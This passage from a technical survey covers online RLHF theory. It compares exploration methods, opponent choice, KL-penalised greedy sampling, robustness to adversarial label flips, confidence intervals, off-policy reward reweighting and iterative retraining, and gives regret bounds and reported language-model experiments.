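A typical proof starts with the reward functions that fit the past labels nearly as well as possible. If the model is correct and the class contains N functions, the martingale version of the Hellinger argument bounds each such function's squared error in preference probabilities, summed over past pairs, by about ln(N/κ) with probability at least 1 − κ.

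The learner then applies *optimism*, which means it picks whichever of these plausible functions predicts the highest achievable reward and follows that function's best policy. The true reward function is also plausible, so the predicted reward is at least as high as the best policy's true reward. The regret in that round is therefore at most the predicted reward minus the true reward of the policy the learner followed.

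The last step is to show that the learner cannot keep overrating its policies. The *eluder dimension* measures how often functions can disagree about a new pair after nearly agreeing on all earlier ones. For linear functions with d features, it is of order d ln T. If the eluder dimension is E, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total error in preference probabilities over T rounds to about √(E · T · ln(N/κ)). With 10 features, a million functions, 100,000 rounds and 95% confidence, this bounds the average error per round at about 0.14, ignoring constants. Each round's error is measured on the new pair the learner has just chosen, and is harder to control than the error on past pairs.

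### Choosing the opponent

As with fixed data, the exponential factor comes from converting probabilities into rewards. At a true reward difference of u, this conversion multiplies the error by 1/σ′(u). Chen and colleagues point out that if one response always comes from a weak policy, u can be as large as the reward range R_max. The conversion factor is then of order exp(R_max).

Suppose two good responses have rewards of 9 and 10, and annotators compare each with a baseline of reward 0. In 10,000 comparisons, the better response loses about 0.5 times on average and the worse one about 1.2 times. Telling them apart reliably takes about 100,000 comparisons of each with the baseline. If annotators compare the two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and 25 comparisons are enough to identify it with about 99% probability.

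The algorithm SE-POPO therefore keeps improving the opponent. It divides training into intervals and fixes a policy, the *sampler*, in each. In every pair, the current policy generates the first response and the sampler generates the second. The learner maximises its fit to the labels plus a bonus for the predicted win rate against the sampler. The first sampler is the reference policy, and the policy learned by the end of each interval becomes the next sampler.

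While the sampler is weak, the best policy beats it almost every time, and the learner's win rate approaches that of the best policy. A win rate well above 50% implies a definite improvement in reward; 73%, for example, corresponds to 1 unit. About R_max intervals are therefore enough to produce a strong sampler. The last step uses an inequality for a response y that leads the sampler's response y′ by at most 1 unit. If y* is the best response, then

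r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The conversion factor is now linear in the reward range. Up to logarithmic factors, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of labels of order

d · R_max⁷ · ln(N/κ)/ε².

A factor of R_max^7 is still large. Converting probabilities at the full range would instead multiply the number of labels by about exp(2R_max), the square of the conversion factor. For R_max = 5, R_max^7 is about 78,000 and exp(2R_max) is about 22,000. For R_max = 10, R_max^7 is the smaller factor, at 10 million compared with about 485 million. The improvement therefore matters mainly when some preferences are nearly certain.

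The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in the features, although the Bradley–Terry model makes them a logistic function of the reward difference. An appendix extends the result to more general classes.

### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

A KL penalty can make an exploration bonus unnecessary. In each round, the algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* fits the reward model by maximum likelihood and computes the optimal policy for that model. It then samples two responses, one from this policy and one from the reference policy.

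Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight τ. The optimal policy rescales the reference probabilities in proportion to exp(r/τ), so it changes none of them by more than a factor of exp(1/τ). The reference policy therefore produces every response that the optimal policy favours, though possibly up to exp(1/τ) times less often. Without a penalty, the best policy could put all its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

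The penalty also makes small reward errors cheap. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model rates one higher by e. The trained policy then favours that response and loses about e²/(8τ) in the penalised objective. Halving the error quarters the loss. Since squared errors shrink roughly like 1/t after t labels, their sum grows like ln T. The regret is at most of order

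exp(1/τ) · E · ln(NT/κ),

where E is again the eluder dimension. This compares with √T for typical objectives without a penalty, but it measures regret on the penalised objective, not on reward alone.

The factor exp(1/τ) is 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1. If rewards span a range b, the factor becomes at least exp(b/τ). The paper's guarantee for a fixed dataset has explicit constants. With a million candidate functions, 95% confidence, ideal coverage and a target error of 0.01, it requires about 200,000 comparisons for τ = 1 and 130 trillion for τ = 0.1. In the paper's simulations, which used τ = 1 and six possible responses, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods.

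Optimism can remove the factor exp(1/τ). In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a logarithmic regret bound for a family of penalties, with a multiplier of C/τ instead of exp(1/τ). The constant C depends on the penalty. It is 1 for the usual KL penalty and at most 1 for a combination of KL and chi-squared divergence. The theorem does not cover chi-squared divergence alone, whose optimal policy can give some responses probability zero. Optimism has a computational disadvantage because its bonus requires a search over plausible reward functions in every round.

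### A bonus for unfamiliar comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute a bonus directly from past comparisons. Let ψ be the feature difference of a new pair, and let V be λI plus the sum of ψψᵀ over earlier pairs. Their method, DEPO, adds

w · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

to the estimated reward difference before predicting the win rate. This amount is large when past comparisons contain little information about the direction ψ. In the theory, the width w includes the factor 1/σ′(S), where S limits the length of the true weight vector. For S = 5 that factor is 150, so the exponential dependence remains.

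The theorem limits *preference regret*, which is the shortfall in win rate against the sampler. In general, the exploration part of the bound is of order exp(O(S)) · d√T. Zhang and colleagues also give a version for diverse data, where the mean of ψψᵀ, given the past, is at least γ in every direction. Its main term is of order

exp(O(S)) · √(dT/γ).

They present this as an improvement, but under their assumptions the gain is at most logarithmic factors. Feature differences have length at most 1, so the mean of ψψᵀ has trace at most 1, and γ cannot exceed 1/d. Hence √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. The result does show how the bound worsens when the comparisons barely explore some directions.

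### Adversarial label flips

An adversary who sees each label before deciding whether to flip it can do more damage than random noise. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) allows up to C such flips in K comparisons. Its learner compares each new behaviour with one fixed reference and needs an upper limit on C.

Flipped labels do the most harm in directions with little data. For a comparison with feature vector z, the algorithm measures uncertainty as u = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ summarises the earlier comparisons. It gives the comparison a weight of min{1, χ/u}, so each flip can add at most χ to the error that the confidence set must allow for. The weight depends on the features but not on the new label, so the martingale argument still holds.

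Their bound covers the average return over the worst outcomes, as well as the ordinary mean. For the mean, and for rewards on a fixed scale, the regret is at most of order

(d/m) · (√K + C),

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the smallest slope of the link function. For the logistic link, 1/m grows exponentially with the reward range.

With 100,000 comparisons, the corruption term exceeds the statistical term after about 316 flips, or 0.3% of the labels. If an adversary flips 1% of the labels, the bound on average regret never falls below about 0.01d/m, however many labels the learner collects. With d = 10 features and m = 1/4, the largest possible logistic slope, this minimum is 0.4.

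Ni and Lai tested the method in simulations with two reward features, 6,000 comparisons and 20 flips, aiming to maximise the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. Under four kinds of attack, its total regret averaged between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version without the weights. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret, but its confidence sets became unreliable. With 80 flips, none of the ten trials had confidence sets that contained the true reward throughout.

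The online results all assume bounded rewards, but they depend on the function class in different ways. The table omits logarithmic factors other than ln N and ln T.

| Method | Function class | Quantity limited and its order | Effect of the reward range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO | Finite, with probabilities linear in d features | Labels needed: d · ln N/ε² | R_max⁷ |
| Greedy sampling | Finite, with eluder dimension E | Penalised regret: E · ln(NT) | At least exp(b/τ) |
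| Optimism, in Wu and colleagues | Finite, with eluder dimension E | Penalised regret: E · ln(NT)/τ | Stated for a range of 1 |
| DEPO | Finite, with rewards linear in d features | Preference regret: √T · ln N + d√T | Exponential, in the second term |
| Weighted fitting, in Ni and Lai | Linear in d features | Regret: d(√K + C) | Exponential for the logistic link |

### Experiments with language models

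Zhang and colleagues compared exploration methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relied on the policy's randomness to explore, and XPO added a reward-based bonus. The same reward model supplied the training labels and scored the first two columns of results, while the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark used a different judge.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score |
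|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6 |

The reported uncertainty in the first column is about half a percentage point, so the smaller differences there are weak evidence. The gain from repeated rounds was larger. DPO's win rate on held-out prompts rose from 62.4% after one round to 72.5% after three, although the later models had also received more labels and training.

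DEPO had a clearer advantage on some programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. It solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for DPO. On hard problems the figures were 9.7% and 8.7%.

Chen and colleagues also used DPO to test the choice of opponent. After three rounds, policies trained on pairs from the current policy beat the base model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one response in each pair came from the reference policy. The average reward differed by about 2.6 points. This agrees with their theory, since good policies and better ones have nearly the same win rate against a weak opponent.

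The implementations differ from the algorithms in the theorems. Computing SE-POPO's full bonus requires new responses during optimisation, so Chen and colleagues dropped the term that needs them. They prove that this changes little when the KL penalty is small, but the remaining bonus rewards the policy for making the sampler's responses less likely, which encourages longer answers. They also tried estimating the full bonus by reweighting old responses, but this performed very poorly because the weights varied so much.

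In its experiments, DEPO replaces its theoretical width with a scale based on the median uncertainty of past pairs. It computes features by averaging a language model's hidden states and projecting them to 512 dimensions, but there is no guarantee that rewards are linear in those features. The experiments used a KL weight of τ = 0.03. Even for rewards between 0 and 1, this would make the greedy-sampling factor exp(1/τ) about 3 × 10¹⁴.

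### Confidence intervals from dependent labels

Developers cannot infer from low regret how precisely they know the reward parameters. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates these parameters and their uncertainty together. The method ranks a fixed set of n items, such as language models. Item i has weight vector θ_i and scores x·θ_i on a prompt with features x. The features and the differences between weight vectors are bounded.

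The algorithm starts with an *ε-greedy* stage. In round t, it compares a random pair of items with probability t^(−α). Otherwise, it compares the item with the highest estimated score against a random opponent. After a set number of rounds, T₀, it makes only the second kind of comparison.

The first stage is necessary because a comparison contains information only about the difference between two items, so the learner needs comparisons that connect all the items. Without this stage, bad initial estimates could keep the learner from collecting the labels that would correct them. In simulations, a learner that never explored had high regret and large estimation errors. A learner that explored throughout estimated the weights best but had higher regret later on. Optimistic scores alone did not solve the problem, because the uncertainty was similar for every item and barely affected the choices.

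After the first stage, the largest error in any θ_i is at most of order

√(n ln T/(p t M)),

where t is the number of rounds so far, M is the number of labels per round and p is the probability that a given pair is available for comparison. Average regret shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

To obtain confidence intervals, Lu and colleagues show that the curvature of the likelihood keeps growing in every direction that the comparisons can identify. Their proof assumes that each item is the best choice on a reasonable share of prompts and that close calls for first place are rare enough. These assumptions rule out a collector that chooses features to confuse the statistician, as in Lattimore's lower bound. A correction step then removes the bias introduced by the fitting penalty, leaving an error that is approximately normal. Over 500 simulated repetitions, coverage of the nominal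 95% intervals approached 95% as labels accumulated.

The theorem requires an impractically long first stage. In one simulation with five items, 20 labels per round, p = 0.3 and α = 1/4, the method worked after exploring for only 200 of the 500 rounds. With these values, the theorem's formula for T₀ gives about 1.6 billion rounds, even before accounting for its unspecified constant.

### Reweighting old labels

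Developers can also adapt a reward model to a new policy without collecting more labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the original comparisons to resemble pairs from the current policy. If π₁ generated the original responses a and b, and π is the current policy, the weight is

w = π(a | x) · π(b | x) / (π₁(a | x) · π₁(b | x)).

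Like the importance weights for adaptive collection, these weights direct the fit toward the best function in the reward class for the target distribution, here pairs from π, even if the class does not contain the true reward. An unweighted fit may not converge to that function even with unlimited data.

Suppose the loss is at most M, the weights are at most W, and 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of the reward class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. With probability at least 1 − κ, the excess risk on pairs from the current policy is at most

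4W𝓡 + WM · √(2 ln(2/κ)/n).

For 100,000 comparisons, reward differences of up to 5 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.043W. It reaches 0.69, the loss from guessing, at W = 16, which happens if the current policy makes both responses in some pair four times as likely as before. A variance-based bound would grow only like √W, as in the work of Bibaut and colleagues, but long responses can produce weights far larger than 16.

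Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces the variance but adds some bias. Reweighting cannot add information about responses absent from the data, so it cannot correct an overestimated reward for a rare response that the dataset misses.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model after blocks of policy updates, because retraining after every update would take too much computation. Their method outperformed standard RLHF, direct preference optimisation and two related corrections on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. The gain came from using the existing labels differently, without collecting more.

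### Repeated retraining

Fresh labels let developers correct errors in the reward model that the policy has started to exploit. In 2025, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied this process in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated preferences. They retrained reward models over several iterations and varied how they combined old and new data, which reward models they used for optimisation, and where each new policy started.

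Overoptimisation tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but each iteration improved performance less than the one before. Restarting from the base policy was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that started from the previous iteration's result often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. The online guarantees do not cover this problem because they assume each update finds the exact optimum, so the starting point makes no difference.
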